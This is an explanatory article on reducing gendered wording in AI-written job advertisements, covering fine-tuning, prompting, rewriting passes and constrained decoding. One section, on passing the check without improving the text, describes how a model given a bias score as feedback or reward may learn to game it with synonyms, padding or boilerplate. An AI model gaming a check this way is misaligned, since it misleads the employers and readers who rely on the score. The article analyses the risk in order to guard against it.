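The averages include some drafts that no employer could publish. With the plain prompts, GPT-3 sometimes described an advertisement instead of writing one. When prompted to advertise for a social worker, it wrote that the advertisement "should list the responsibilities and qualifications of a social worker". In other cases its output defined the job, for instance by stating that an artist is someone who creates artwork.

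The neutrality instructions caused a new failure, in which the model repeated the instruction as if it were a fact about the vacancy. When asked for a gender-neutral advertisement for an engineer, it wrote one sentence about wanting an engineer for the team and then added, "This is a gender neutral job ad." Such a draft could get a low score because it is so short and empty that it has few words to match, so counting it as a success would be a mistake.

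Fine-tuning replaced these failures with others. A request for a plumber advertisement produced one for a temporary staff nurse in Exeter. A draft for an engineer had the right job and a convincing layout, but one of its requirements was "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values". One for a writer ended by repeating the word "bonus" dozens of times. The model seems to have learned the form of British job advertisements better than how to match an advertisement to a request.

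Borchers and colleagues give these mistakes as examples but don't say how common they were, which matters because such mistakes can affect both of their measures. If many requests for plumbers produced advertisements for nurses, some of the improvement for male jobs would come from advertising a different job. The realism figures would not reflect this error, because an advertisement for a nurse can look human to a judge who only has to say whether a person or a machine wrote it. The classifier processed only the first 500 characters, so it could easily have missed a draft that became repetitive near the end.

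### How much of the fine-tuning result is real?

The fine-tuned drafts averaged 260 words and the plain ones 82, which is a concern because the composite score divides by the number of words. An 82-word plain draft with a score of 0.059 has about 19 matches with the four word lists. If a draft from the low-scoring version has 260 words, a score 41.8% lower means about 36 matches, so a reader would see nearly twice as many listed words despite the lower score.

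This is an improvement only if readers notice such words less in a longer text. The extra text in the fine-tuned drafts was still useful, because it included salaries, specific responsibilities and required experience, which the plain drafts often lacked.

The comparison between the fine-tuned versions is the best evidence that length can't explain everything. The version trained on all the advertisements scored 17.1% below plain GPT-3, close to the 15.4% for the real advertisements it imitated. Longer and more factual drafts could account for all of this drop. But compared with that version, the one trained on the lowest-scoring advertisements scored about 30% lower, and the one trained on the highest-scoring advertisements scored about 31% higher.

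All three versions used the same method and the same source of examples, so the choice of examples most likely caused the difference. The training needed only 127 advertisements, eight or nine for each job. The researchers concluded that careful selection matters more than sample size, which seems right within this experiment. However, they trained only one model on each set, so the 600 drafts from each model show how that model behaves, but not how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

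A more basic problem is that the experiment used the same score to select the examples and to judge the drafts. It therefore shows that GPT-3 could learn to imitate low-scoring advertisements, but not that the drafts were less gendered in any other sense. A model could reach a low score by describing a relentless, hard-driving engineer in words that are not on the lists. It could also switch to feminine words, which the composite does not count. And if the lowest-scoring tenth consisted mostly of dry lists of shifts and pay rates, the model may have learned to write dry lists. That might be a good way to write a neutral advertisement, but it is different from learning to avoid stereotypes.

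Borchers and colleagues ask for tests with independent measures. One inexpensive test would be to score the existing drafts with a measure that was not used in the selection, such as the density of feminine words, or to ask a few hundred people what sort of person each advertisement seems aimed at. If readers noticed a difference between the low-scoring and high-scoring versions, the result would be much more convincing.

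A company that fine-tunes a model on its own past advertisements, perhaps only to get the house style right, will also teach the model any gendered wording they contain. In this experiment, training on 125 high-scoring advertisements was enough to make the drafts worse than those of the unmodified model. The whole study cost $362.84 in computing, so the expense of training is no obstacle, and the harder part is choosing which advertisements to train on.

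### Goals, word lists and examples

An employer can instruct a model in quite different ways, so the failure of nine prompts in 2022 does not show that instructions in general fail. The simplest way is to state a goal, such as "write an unbiased advertisement", without defining bias. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022), a study of how models write about people in various occupations, used six instructions ordered from general to specific. The most general was "Imagine a world with no bias regarding gender." The more specific ones stated what the model should do, such as write about all genders with equal probability.

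That last instruction shows why a good instruction for one task may be useless for another. It makes sense when a model invents a story about an engineer, because the model can vary the character's gender. An advertisement has no such character, only a reader of unknown gender. An equivalent instruction for advertisements would have to concern the wording, such as "Describe what the person will do, and leave out adjectives about personality."

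An employer can also give the model a list of words to avoid. The list makes clear what the employer means, and anyone can check the result by searching the draft. However, the model may replace "competitive" with an unlisted word such as "driven". A long list also puts all the unwanted words into the prompt, which could in principle make some of them more likely to appear, though a model that follows instructions well should not have much trouble with this.

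An employer can also paste a few good advertisements into the prompt and ask for another in the same style. This is similar to fine-tuning on selected examples, except that the model doesn't change and the effect lasts only for that conversation. The approach is promising, given how much GPT-3 learned from eight or nine advertisements per job. As with fine-tuning, the model may copy the salary or location along with the tone, and the employer still has to know which advertisements are good.

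Borchers and colleagues tested only prompts that stated a goal or described the employer. They gave GPT-3 no word lists or sample advertisements. Their finding that prompts don't work therefore applies to the vaguest kind of instruction, though this is also the kind a busy recruiter is most likely to write.

### How do newer models respond?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment with a newer model. This is a serious gap, since a study of GPT-3 is a poor guide to what models do today. A current model is unlikely to reply to a request for an advertisement with a remark about what the advertisement should contain. But following instructions better does not necessarily make the wording more neutral, because a model can still interpret "gender-neutral" narrowly.

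The most direct figures on later models come from Develop Diverse, a company that sells software for checking job advertisements. It has an interest in showing that general-purpose models write these advertisements badly, and it scores advertisements on its own scale, where 90 or more out of 100 counts as inclusive. In its study of 1,439 advertisements, a linguist explained diversity and inclusion to GPT-4 and then asked it for inclusive advertisements. These scored 40.9 on average, compared with 57.8 for human-written advertisements with the same titles.

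The company describes this as 29.3% more bias, but it is a 29.3% fall in the inclusivity score, which covers age, disability and ethnicity as well as gender. Oddly, GPT-4's advertisements scored lower than the human ones for both women (48.1 against 61.3) and men (88.4 against 93.7). Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of GPT-4 advertisements written without the instruction, so even if we accept the scale, we can't tell whether the linguist's explanation helped, did nothing or made matters worse.

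Develop Diverse also gave a similar request to three models from 2024, asking each for ten advertisements, one per position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.9 on average, GPT-4o 46.1 and Gemini 1.5 32.2. Ten drafts per model is a small sample, but Claude scored highest for nine of the ten positions, which suggests that models respond differently to the request. All three models have since been replaced, so the ranking itself has no practical use.

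Develop Diverse's *Inclusive job ads* gives a more informative example of what an instruction can do to the wording. The company asked a language model to make an existing advertisement for a recruiter inclusive towards everyone, and the score rose from 36 to 45. It says that such rewrites added general statements about diversity and warm phrases such as "We care deeply about", but that some advertisements scored worse afterwards and results varied between runs. Develop Diverse sells a rival product, and its evidence concerns edited advertisements rather than first drafts. Still, the tendency to add warm phrases is plausible, because a model may well treat "inclusive" as "friendly" and so add communal words without removing any agentic ones.

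Mentioning the audience could have a similar effect. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, messages for women were more communal, emotional and polite, and those for men were more direct, across the models tested. The study did not include job advertisements, but an employer who tells a model to "make this appeal to women" may get the stereotype that a neutral advertisement is supposed to avoid. "Appeal equally to men and women" may be safer, or it may produce a mixture of both stereotypes.

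*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines two prompt-based remedies for gender bias in a different recruitment task, with ChatGPT acting as a hiring manager. The remedies succeed if the model treats male and female applicants alike, which it could learn to do without writing its advertisements any differently.

An employer can get a rough answer for a particular model by taking one real vacancy with its full details, generating 50 or 100 drafts with and without the instruction, and counting masculine and feminine words separately. Keeping the drafts to the same length would avoid the main problem with the GPT-3 comparison.

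Recent work on fine-tuning has mostly pursued other goals. In *From ‘Showgirls’ to ‘Performers’*, Bartl and Leavy compiled 692 English terms that specify a gender, such as "showgirl", with neutral alternatives, and used them to fine-tune models on more inclusive text. Replacing such terms is a better-defined task than choosing neutral adjectives. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) trains models on IPIS, a purpose-built set of instructions. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) deals with job descriptions, but its training signal comes from software that recommends jobs, so nobody has to decide in advance which words are neutral.

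## Can a second pass remove gendered wording from a finished draft?

A second pass can remove listed gendered words from almost any draft, because a program can search for them. It is harder to do this without changing the job described or replacing a masculine stereotype with a feminine one. The most detailed test of rewriting used texts that weren't job advertisements, and its results were mixed. A student project edited real LinkedIn advertisements but left many of them hard to read. No independent study appears to have tested a current model as an editor of job advertisements.

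### The procedure

An employer can run a rewrite pass by hand, with a chat service or with a short program. The steps are the same in each case:

1. Score the draft, counting masculine and feminine words separately.
2. Find the sentences that contain the listed words. In the invented advertisement for a pricing engineer, the first sentence has three of the four masculine words. The second has one masculine and one feminine word, so a program that subtracts one count from the other would leave it alone.
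3. Rewrite those sentences and leave the rest as they are.
4. Compare the result with the original. Duties, qualifications, pay, location and names all have to match.
5. Score the new version with the same list, and compare the lengths too, since extra text lowers the density by itself.
6. Repeat or stop, according to a rule chosen beforehand.

Skipping the comparison with the original is easy but risky, because models sometimes change facts when they rewrite. In *Foundation Models at Work*, some rewritten job descriptions had "MIT" in place of "NVIDIA", "Paris" in place of "Princeton" and "would" in place of "wont". Such errors were relatively infrequent among the 400 descriptions in the test sample, though the researchers did not count them systematically. A score based on a list of gendered words doesn't detect them, because none of the swapped words is on the list. A program can check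 that every name, number and place in the original also appears in the new version, but someone who knows the job has to judge whether a requirement has become vaguer.

One reasonable rule is to stop editing when every remaining listed word describes something the job involves, or after two rounds, whichever comes first. If a new sentence gets a fact wrong, the editor restores the old one. A target of zero listed words is a bad rule because it would force the editor to replace accurate terms, such as "analyst" in the job title "data analyst".

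### Changing a word, a sentence or the whole text

The table shows the invented advertisement after two kinds of edit, with scores from the Gaucher list.

| Version | Text | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | We need a confident, analytical engineer to lead our pricing team. You will set challenging goals, support colleagues and report to the director. | 4/23 (17.4%) | 1/23 (4.3%) |
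| Words replaced | We need a capable, methodical engineer to head our pricing team. You will set demanding goals, support colleagues and report to the director. | 0/23 (0%) | 1/23 (4.3%) |
| Sentences rewritten | We need an engineer to run our pricing team and work out prices from data. You will set the team's goals, support colleagues and report to the director. | 0/28 (0%) | 1/28 (3.6%) |

Word substitution removes every masculine match, but replacing "challenging goals" with "demanding goals" leaves the wording at least as tough. Blocking listed words during generation can also lead the model to use unlisted synonyms. Replacing "analytical" with "methodical" changes the job requirement, since a careful engineer may be poor at analysis. The advertisement now has one feminine word and no masculine ones, so it counts as feminine-coded under the usual rule, and a checking tool might flag it.

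The sentence rewrite replaces "analytical" with a task, so candidates learn more about the job. However, the original did not mention data, so the task is a guess that the employer would have to confirm. The rewrite also drops "confident", because no duty corresponds to it, and "challenging", which may be a loss if the goals are hard to meet.

Substitution works best for words that name a gender, such as "headmaster", which has an obvious replacement in "principal". Few trait words have such a clear equivalent, so some tools suggest changes and let the user decide. One such tool comes from the European project DIVERSIFAIR. According to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI Language Tool for Inclusive Hiring* (2026), it works in English, Dutch, German and French, highlighting five types of biased wording and offering alternatives.

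Ongig, which sells a similar tool, reports in *Job Description Gender Bias in 2026* (2026) that its users most often agreed to replace "strong" (42 times), "lead" (26) and "independently" (13) between 1 January and 13 July. These counts are small and come from a company with a product to promote. They also cover only accepted suggestions, so they don't show how often recruiters kept "lead" because the job involved leading people.

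A model can also rewrite the whole advertisement. This can fix a tone that no single word causes, but the model could change any fact in the advertisement, and it is hard to tell which edit affected the score. Develop Diverse used this approach in the test where a recruiter advertisement gained only nine points out of 100. For a draft that is mostly sound, rewriting a few sentences seems the better compromise. If the wording is bad throughout, the employer might as well generate a new draft from the vacancy details.

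### Rewriting the sentences that a classifier selects

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on sentence rewriting. Its revised version of May 2025 tests the method on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. These texts all describe people, and Wan and Chang wanted to stop models from portraying some groups as achievers and others as helpers, so any lesson for job advertisements is an inference.

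Wan and Chang first needed a program that could label a sentence agentic or communal without a word list. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, rephrase each one in both styles. Two people checked the labels, which left 3,724 sentences. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model. It labelled 91.69% of the 373 test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for a program that matched words from lists.

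The figure for word matching is misleading. Exactly 174 of the 373 test sentences (46.65%) were communal, so the program seems to have labelled every sentence communal. This probably reflects how it handled sentences without listed words more than the quality of the lists. The classifier's figure may also be too high, because GPT-3.5 had deliberately made the test sentences agentic or communal, and ordinary sentences are less clear-cut. Job advertisements also contain many sentences like "Applications close on Friday", which the classifier would have to label agentic or communal because it has no neutral label.

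After the classifier labels a finished text, a language model receives the text and the labels, with an instruction to make the communal phrases more agentic. The prompt gives the example of a lawyer who is "always warm and helpful to all her coworkers". The edited version replaces this with "great leadership in her team", which is a different claim about her. In another example, the model rewrote four sentences of a generated review of a professor called Carmen and added that she uses "effective teaching strategies", which the original did not mention. The number of agentic sentences rose from four to five out of nine.

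Wan and Chang tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all of them small or old by today's standards, with 96 prompts for each kind of text. For comparison, they added an instruction to the original prompt to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They measured bias by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones, then calculating how much this gap varied between groups. A score of zero means that the model described every group with the same balance. These are the scores for gender:

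| Model and text | Unedited | Instruction in prompt | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 21.93 | 29.55 | 6.59 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 6.35 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 40.99 | 3.15 | 13.33 |
| Mistral, biographies | 45.08 | 29.22 | 17.40 |
| Mistral, reviews | 0.05 | 103.77 | 31.84 |
| Mistral, letters | 38.76 | 89.50 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 14.28 | 60.12 | 18.47 |
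| Llama 3, reviews | 16.26 | 2.85 | 8.92 |
| Llama 3, letters | 21.60 | 27.58 | 1.66 |
| *Average* | *22.8* | *40.1* | *15.5* |

Selective rewriting lowered the gender score in six of the nine cases, and the instruction lowered it in three. Wan and Chang also combined the scores for gender, for race and for the two together into one score. On this combined score, rewriting did best in five cases, the instruction in two and the unedited text in two. Rewriting worsened the combined score in three cases, and the instruction worsened it in four.

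The individual rows are unreliable. Mistral's unedited reviews scored 0.05 here but 36.61 in the full benchmark, which used 600 prompts. Such a good starting score was almost certainly luck, so the changes from it are hard to interpret. The pattern across all nine cases is better evidence, and it favours rewriting over the instruction.

Rewriting can also widen a gap between groups while doing what the prompt asks, because it can change the texts about each group by different amounts. In Mistral's reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose by 27 percentage points for Black men but 13 for Black women.

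To use the method, an employer would usually have to reverse it so that the model toned down agentic sentences, which Wan and Chang did not test. Two reference letters are fair if they describe equally good candidates in the same way, but a job advertisement has no second group to compare with, so someone has to decide what balance of wording is neutral for the vacancy. The classifier that chose the sentences also graded the result, a weakness shared by the fine-tuning experiment with GPT-3.

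### A test on LinkedIn advertisements

Ghilain drew the data for a master's thesis at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, from 23,349 American job advertisements that appeared on LinkedIn in July 2023. A master's thesis isn't peer-reviewed like a journal article, but this one includes enough examples for readers to judge the rewriting for themselves.

The thesis scores each advertisement with a formula:

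score = S1 + 2 × S2

S1 measures the balance of listed masculine and feminine words, and S2 measures whether the text's embedding lies closer to masculine or feminine words. Positive scores are masculine. The formula, which gives S2 double weight, comes from *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* (Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues, 2022). Ghilain justifies the double weight by arguing that implicit signals often reveal more than listed words. Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues chose it because it gave the best fit in their regression, which doesn't show how readers weigh the two measures.

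For the rewriting, Ghilain trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the embeddings of single words. The training penalized output that still pointed along a "gender direction", the direction in which the embeddings of pairs such as "he" and "she" differ. The program then replaced each strongly gendered word with the word whose embedding was closest to the autoencoder's output.

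The average gender component fell by 15% for words that the thesis classes as neutral and by 18% for those it classes as gendered. The thesis reports an overall reduction of 19.21%, which is hard to reconcile with these two lower figures. The neutral words also had a larger gender component than the gendered words both before and after the reduction, so the measure may not capture gender very well.

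Ghilain also compared 100 rewritten advertisements with their originals by hand. Only 14 were perfect, 30 were good, 26 were acceptable but imprecise, 18 had lost part of their meaning and 12 were poor. One poor rewrite turned a request for an entry-level designer at a structural engineering firm into one for an "architectural lawyer". Even the thesis's example of a perfect rewrite contains the ungrammatical phrase "Providing assist for field sales personnel".

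In an advertisement for a business manager, the program moved First Baptist Church from Texas to Florida and renamed it "doggy Baptist Church". It replaced knowledge of American accounting rules with knowledge of international ones, which is a different qualification. It changed "independently" to "autonomously", although the Gaucher list counts both as masculine. It also changed "collaboratively", which isn't on the list, to "cooperatively", which the list counts as feminine.

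These errors are unsurprising in a program that replaces one word at a time without information about the sentence. A current language model is very unlikely to write "architectural lawyer", so the thesis is a poor guide to how fluent a rewrite would be today. The change of accounting rules is more relevant, because a fluent editor could make the same mistake and a busy recruiter might not notice.

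The last part of the thesis simulates a recommendation system. For each advertisement, the program ranked 1,000 LinkedIn profiles by how closely their vocabulary matched the text and kept the top 100. Ghilain inferred gender from first names and found that, after rewriting, the share of women in the top 100 rose slightly for most advertisements and fell for some.

This is weak evidence that rewriting helps women. The thesis measures relative change, so a rise from 10 women to 20 counts as +100%, while a fall from 20 to 10 counts as only −50%. This alone could account for some of the large gains. The rewriting also scrambled many ordinary words, which could move profiles up or down for reasons unrelated to gender. Replacing the same number of words at random would have been a useful control. No job seeker saw the new advertisements, although Ghilain claims in the abstract that they "reach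 a more gender-balanced audience".

### Too many communal words

A rewriter that removes agentic words may fill the gap with communal ones. Suppose an employer asks a model to make the pricing advertisement less masculine, and it writes:

> We need a supportive, understanding engineer to nurture our pricing team. You will set goals together, support colleagues and report to the director.

The masculine density is zero, so a check that counts only masculine words would pass this version, but the feminine density has risen from 4.3% to 21.7%. The advertisement now leans more strongly feminine than the original leaned masculine. It also no longer mentions that the engineer is in charge of anyone.

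A net score has a different loophole. The original has three more masculine words than feminine ones, so an editor could bring the score to zero by adding three feminine words without removing any masculine ones.

Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues recommend something close to this. They argue that an employer can't always find a neutral word for a trait the job needs, and should then keep the word and offset it with words of the opposite kind. They divided their word list into strong and weak terms and estimated how far each occurrence moves the bias score:

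| Type of word | Change in score per occurrence |
|---|---|
| Strongly masculine | +0.158 |
| Weakly masculine | +0.007 |
| Strongly feminine | −0.182 |
| Weakly feminine | −0.144 |

For each advertisement, their algorithm searches for word counts close to the originals that add up to a bias score of zero. On 100,000 real advertisements, it reduced the average size of the bias from 0.41 to 0.06. This reduction is largely built into the method, since the algorithm considers only counts that its own formula scores as zero. The remaining bias is probably due to rounding.

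The study is peer-reviewed, which is rare in this area, but it outputs only a recommended number of words of each type, not a rewritten advertisement. Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues say that no suitable algorithm existed to turn these numbers into a full text. A language model could now attempt it. The weights would strongly favour adding feminine words, because adding one weakly feminine word lowers the score about twenty times as much as deleting a weakly masculine one.

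The extra feminine words may not help, since the British data tentatively linked them to a slightly smaller share of women. Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management reject "feminizing" because they believe it can provoke a backlash and lead to discrimination against women who don't present themselves as feminine. They prefer to replace masculine words with neutral ones.

An Australian study had ChatGPT write neutral and feminine-leaning versions of job advertisements. According to Cultural Infusion's *Developing a Large-Scale Language Model* (2024), women in the user research preferred the feminine-leaning version, but the neutral one reduced bias more. Employers may therefore have to choose between appealing to women and reducing bias, though preferring an advertisement in user research doesn't mean someone would apply for the job.

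The simplest protection is to limit both masculine and feminine word counts, so that a rewrite fails if its feminine density rises much above the original's. Telling the model to describe tasks and leave out personality should also help, since the rewrite then needs fewer replacement adjectives.

### Passing the check without improving the text

If a program repeats the rewrite until the score is good enough, some texts will pass because they are better and others because the check made a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 8% of gendered sentences, and a model produces ten versions of a sentence that are all equally gendered. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, compared with 8% for a single version.

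The problem gets worse if the model receives the score after each attempt, because it can then find what lowers the score. It may switch to unlisted synonyms, make the advertisement longer or, if the score uses embeddings, add a standard equality notice. If a developer also trains the model with the score as a reward, the model will use these tricks in first drafts as well.

Limiting the number of rounds reduces this risk, and so does a final check with a measure the program hasn't used, such as a few readers' impressions of the old and new versions.

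## Can a model be stopped from using listed words while it writes?

An employer who controls the software that runs the model can block it from producing listed words, although several commercial interfaces no longer offer this setting. A ban doesn't change the meaning the model was about to express, so the model may just write a close substitute. No published study appears to have tested such bans on job advertisements (Borchers and colleagues tried only prompts and fine-tuning). Most of the evidence comes from fiction, a word game and single sentences.

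### Banning a single word

Constrained decoding works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model chooses between. Before drawing each token at random, the software sets the probability of every banned token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.

Suppose a draft has reached "We want a", and the model gives "confident" a probability of 0.30, "skilled" 0.25, "driven" 0.20, "careful" 0.05 and all other words together 0.20 (the numbers are invented). Banning "confident" leaves probabilities that add up to 0.70. Dividing each of them by 0.70, so that they sum to 1, raises "skilled" to 0.357 and "driven" to 0.286.

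Banning "confident" cuts the chance of a listed word at this point from 30% to zero, because "driven" isn't on the Gaucher list. But the chance of either "confident" or "driven" falls only from 50% to 28.6%, so the score improves far more than the tone does. Adding "driven" to the ban would help here, but the employer would also have to think of every other substitute.

OpenAI gives two examples of how a model responds to a banned word in its instructions for token penalties. When a developer bans "pot" from a recipe generator, the model may write "saucepan", which is what the developer wanted. Banning "time" after "Once upon a" changes more of the text. Instead of starting a fairy tale, the model continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Poe's "The Raven", because every later word depends on the earlier ones.

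### Why a word list is hard to enforce

OpenAI's setting works on tokens, and one word can correspond to several. For example, "time" is one token with a space before it and another without, and capital letters can produce more. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, a 2024 paper on keeping offensive words out of generated text, needed 871 tokens to cover its list and the versions with a leading space. Some of those tokens were a problem only in combination with others.

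A longer word may also consist of several tokens, none of which is objectionable by itself. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token blocks every other word that starts with it. If a model writes "competitive" as "comp" and "etitive", banning the second token could also block "repetitive".

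Stems make this worse, because an entry like "compet*" covers an open-ended set of words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tried a rule that bans any token that starts with a forbidden stem or could be the start of one. Taken literally, the rule would ban the article "a" whenever "analy*" is on the list.

A narrower rule has the opposite problem, because the model can still write a listed word with a different ending. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) reports this in translation from English to Czech, a language with many word endings. Training the system on stems reduced the problem, but it persisted in many cases.

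Harmless uses of listed words distort a count only slightly, but they matter more for a ban. If a program bans "lead*" and "analy*", a logistics firm can't mention lead times and no employer can use the job title "data analyst".

### Tracking a partly written word

Better software tracks the letters written so far. It stores the list as a prefix tree, in which entries that start with the same letters share a branch until they differ. "Compet*" and "confident", for example, share "co". An automaton follows the draft through this tree, moving along a branch with each letter and returning to the start when a new word begins. The table uses invented tokens to show what the automaton would do with these two entries.

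| Current word so far | Next tokens it blocks | Next tokens it allows |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | "competitive", "competent" | "comp", "conf", "skilled" |
| comp | "etitive", "etent" | "uter", "lete" |
| confident | a space, a comma, a full stop | "ial", "ly" |

The listed words are stored as characters, but the model writes tokens, so the software also has to work out where each token would lead in the tree. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) does this with a transducer, a second automaton that converts tokens into characters.

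The last row of the table shows a weakness. "Confident" is an exact entry, so the automaton has to allow "confidential". But once the model has written "confident", it can't end the word there, so it may write "a confidential engineer".

Paech and colleagues' program avoids this problem by backtracking. It lets the model finish a banned word or phrase, then returns to the first token of that word or phrase, lowers the token's probability and draws again. They tested it on stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases. With 8,000 entries, simple token bans reduced the writing quality from 68 to 28 out of 100, as graded by GPT-5, and the stories became repetitive and incoherent. Backtracking removed every listed phrase and slightly raised the quality.

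That rise may partly reflect the choice of list, because removing clichés from a story should please a grader anyway, while removing "analytical" from an advertisement has no such benefit. But the Gaucher list has only 82 entries, so a collapse like the one with 8,000 entries seems unlikely. Backtracking cuts generation speed by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000, but this hardly matters for a 300-word text.

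### Is it enough to put the list in the prompt?

Candussio and colleagues compared bans with instructions in the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using five forbidden ones. They gave 194 Italian cards to Gemma 3 4B and to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that can reason before it answers. Each description could have up to 30 words. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules, which also excluded words related to the forbidden ones.

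| Model | List in prompt | Token ban | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, Gemma's descriptions avoided them only 34% of the time. Under the two kinds of ban, almost all the failures were cases where the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which the bans didn't cover. The bans therefore worked nearly as well as they could. Listing the words in the prompt also worked well, especially when the model could reason first, which is encouraging for employers who can't control the decoding.

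A job advertisement is about ten times as long as a Taboo description. If each 30-word passage independently had a 97.4% chance of containing no listed words, about 77% of 300-word advertisements would contain none. The true figure could be lower because the Gaucher list has 82 entries rather than five, or higher because Taboo forbids the words a player needs most. In either case, a search of the finished draft would find any listed words.

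Weak evidence suggests that instructing a model to avoid words makes its text vaguer than banning them through backtracking does. When Gemma guessed the word from its own descriptions, the right answer was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of descriptions written with backtracking and 11.3% of those written from the prompt, a difference of about 11 cards. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes a model overcautious, while a ban pushes it towards a precise paraphrase.

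### Penalties and classifiers

An employer may want to make a word rarer without banning it. OpenAI's token setting accepts any value from −100 to 100, and −100 blocks the token in most cases. The software adds the value to the model's raw score for the token, so a penalty of −1 multiplies the token's weight by about 0.37 before the weights are rescaled into probabilities. Finding the right value takes trial and error. In OpenAI's example of making the word "microwave" more likely on a recipe site, a bonus of 1 was often too weak, 10 was too strong and 5 worked.

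Classifier-guided decoding dates from a time when models followed instructions poorly. A separate program, the classifier, estimates for each possible next token how likely the finished text is to have the desired property. The software multiplies this estimate by the model's own probability for the token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here is the invented example again, with a classifier that gives "confident" and "driven" a 20% chance of leading to a neutral advertisement, "careful" 70%, and "skilled" and the other words 60%.

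| Next word | No control | Ban on "confident" | Penalty of −1 on "confident" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.300 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| skilled | 0.250 | 0.357 | 0.309 | 0.370 |
| driven | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.099 |
| careful | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.062 | 0.086 |
| others | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.296 |

Only the classifier makes "driven" less likely, because it doesn't depend on a list. However, it needs training on advertisements that people have already judged neutral or gendered, and it has to assess unfinished text. *Foundation Models at Work* comes closest to a test on job advertisements. Its method, AutoRefine, re-ranks possible next tokens using feedback from job-matching software.

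A fixed penalty applies equally to "confident engineer" and "data analyst". Paech and colleagues' soft ban comes closer to separating them, because its effect depends on how likely the alternatives are. At one setting, it divides the probability of a banned word by 100, and the program then discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the example, "confident" would fall from 0.30 to 0.003 and be discarded, because "skilled" has a probability of 0.25.

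After "We are hiring a data", on the other hand, "analyst" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. Dividing the probability of "analyst" by 100 still leaves it about 20 times as likely as the other word, so it stays. At a somewhat stronger setting, the soft ban removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when they were requested in the prompt. It should keep many job titles in the same way, though "lead time" would remain only where the model had no good synonym.

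### Why a ban differs from discarding bad drafts

An employer could also let the model write freely and throw away every draft that contains a listed word. This gives different results from banning the words as the model writes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows why with a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and exactly one must be a 1. The valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. Discarding the invalid texts leaves each of these with a probability of one third.

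If software enforces the rule digit by digit, the first digit is still 1 half the time, and the other digits must then be 0. So 100 has a probability of one half, while 010 and 001 each have a probability of one quarter. The software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how many there are or how likely the model would have been to write them.

Banning listed words as a model writes an advertisement can give different results from discarding finished drafts that contain them. Suppose a model begins half its drafts with "We want a" and uses a listed word in 90% of those. It begins the other half with "You will" and uses a listed word in 10% of those. Out of 100 drafts, five of the first kind and 45 of the second contain no listed word. If the employer discards the rest, 90% of the remaining drafts begin with "You will" and describe the work. With a word-by-word ban, half the drafts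 still open with a sentence about the candidate's character, using a different adjective.

Discarding whole drafts is therefore the better method in principle. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constrained decoding, sets the standard that a rule should leave the relative probabilities of all permitted texts unchanged, and discarding whole drafts meets it. If one acceptable advertisement is three times as likely as another without the rule, it should still be three times as likely with it.

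The usual objection to generating drafts until one contains no listed words is that it may take too many drafts, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee how many. For job advertisements the number may be manageable. If a model used masculine words as often as the Canadian advertisements for male-dominated jobs did, and these words occurred independently, roughly one 300-word draft in 18 would have none. Excluding feminine words as well would bring this down to about one in 100. A model that used listed words more often than those advertisements did would need many more drafts.

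A version that needs less computation is to generate a fixed number of drafts and keep the one with the best score. On the same assumptions, 20 drafts would include at least one without masculine words about two thirds of the time. Otherwise, the employer takes the draft with the fewest. Some older interfaces have a "best of" setting, which Microsoft documents for OpenAI's models, but it selects the draft with the highest probability under the model, so the employer has to count the words separately. As with repeated rewriting, the chosen draft may score well only because of a gap in the list, so someone still has to read it.

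Making a model include a word is harder than stopping it from using one. For example, an employer might want every advertisement that contains "confident" to contain a communal word too. Software can prevent the text from ending until such a word appears, but the model writes the earlier text without taking this requirement into account. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this tends to produce longer texts than the ideal method, because the early part does little to make the required word likely. In an advertisement, this would probably add a sentence at the end about supportive colleagues.

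### What commercial interfaces allow

In May 2026, OpenAI still listed token penalties among the settings for Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers, but not every model accepts them. In July 2025, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, listed the penalties as unsupported for reasoning models. In May 2026, Microsoft still warned in its guide, which covers the GPT-5 series, that reasoning models don't accept the same settings as other models.

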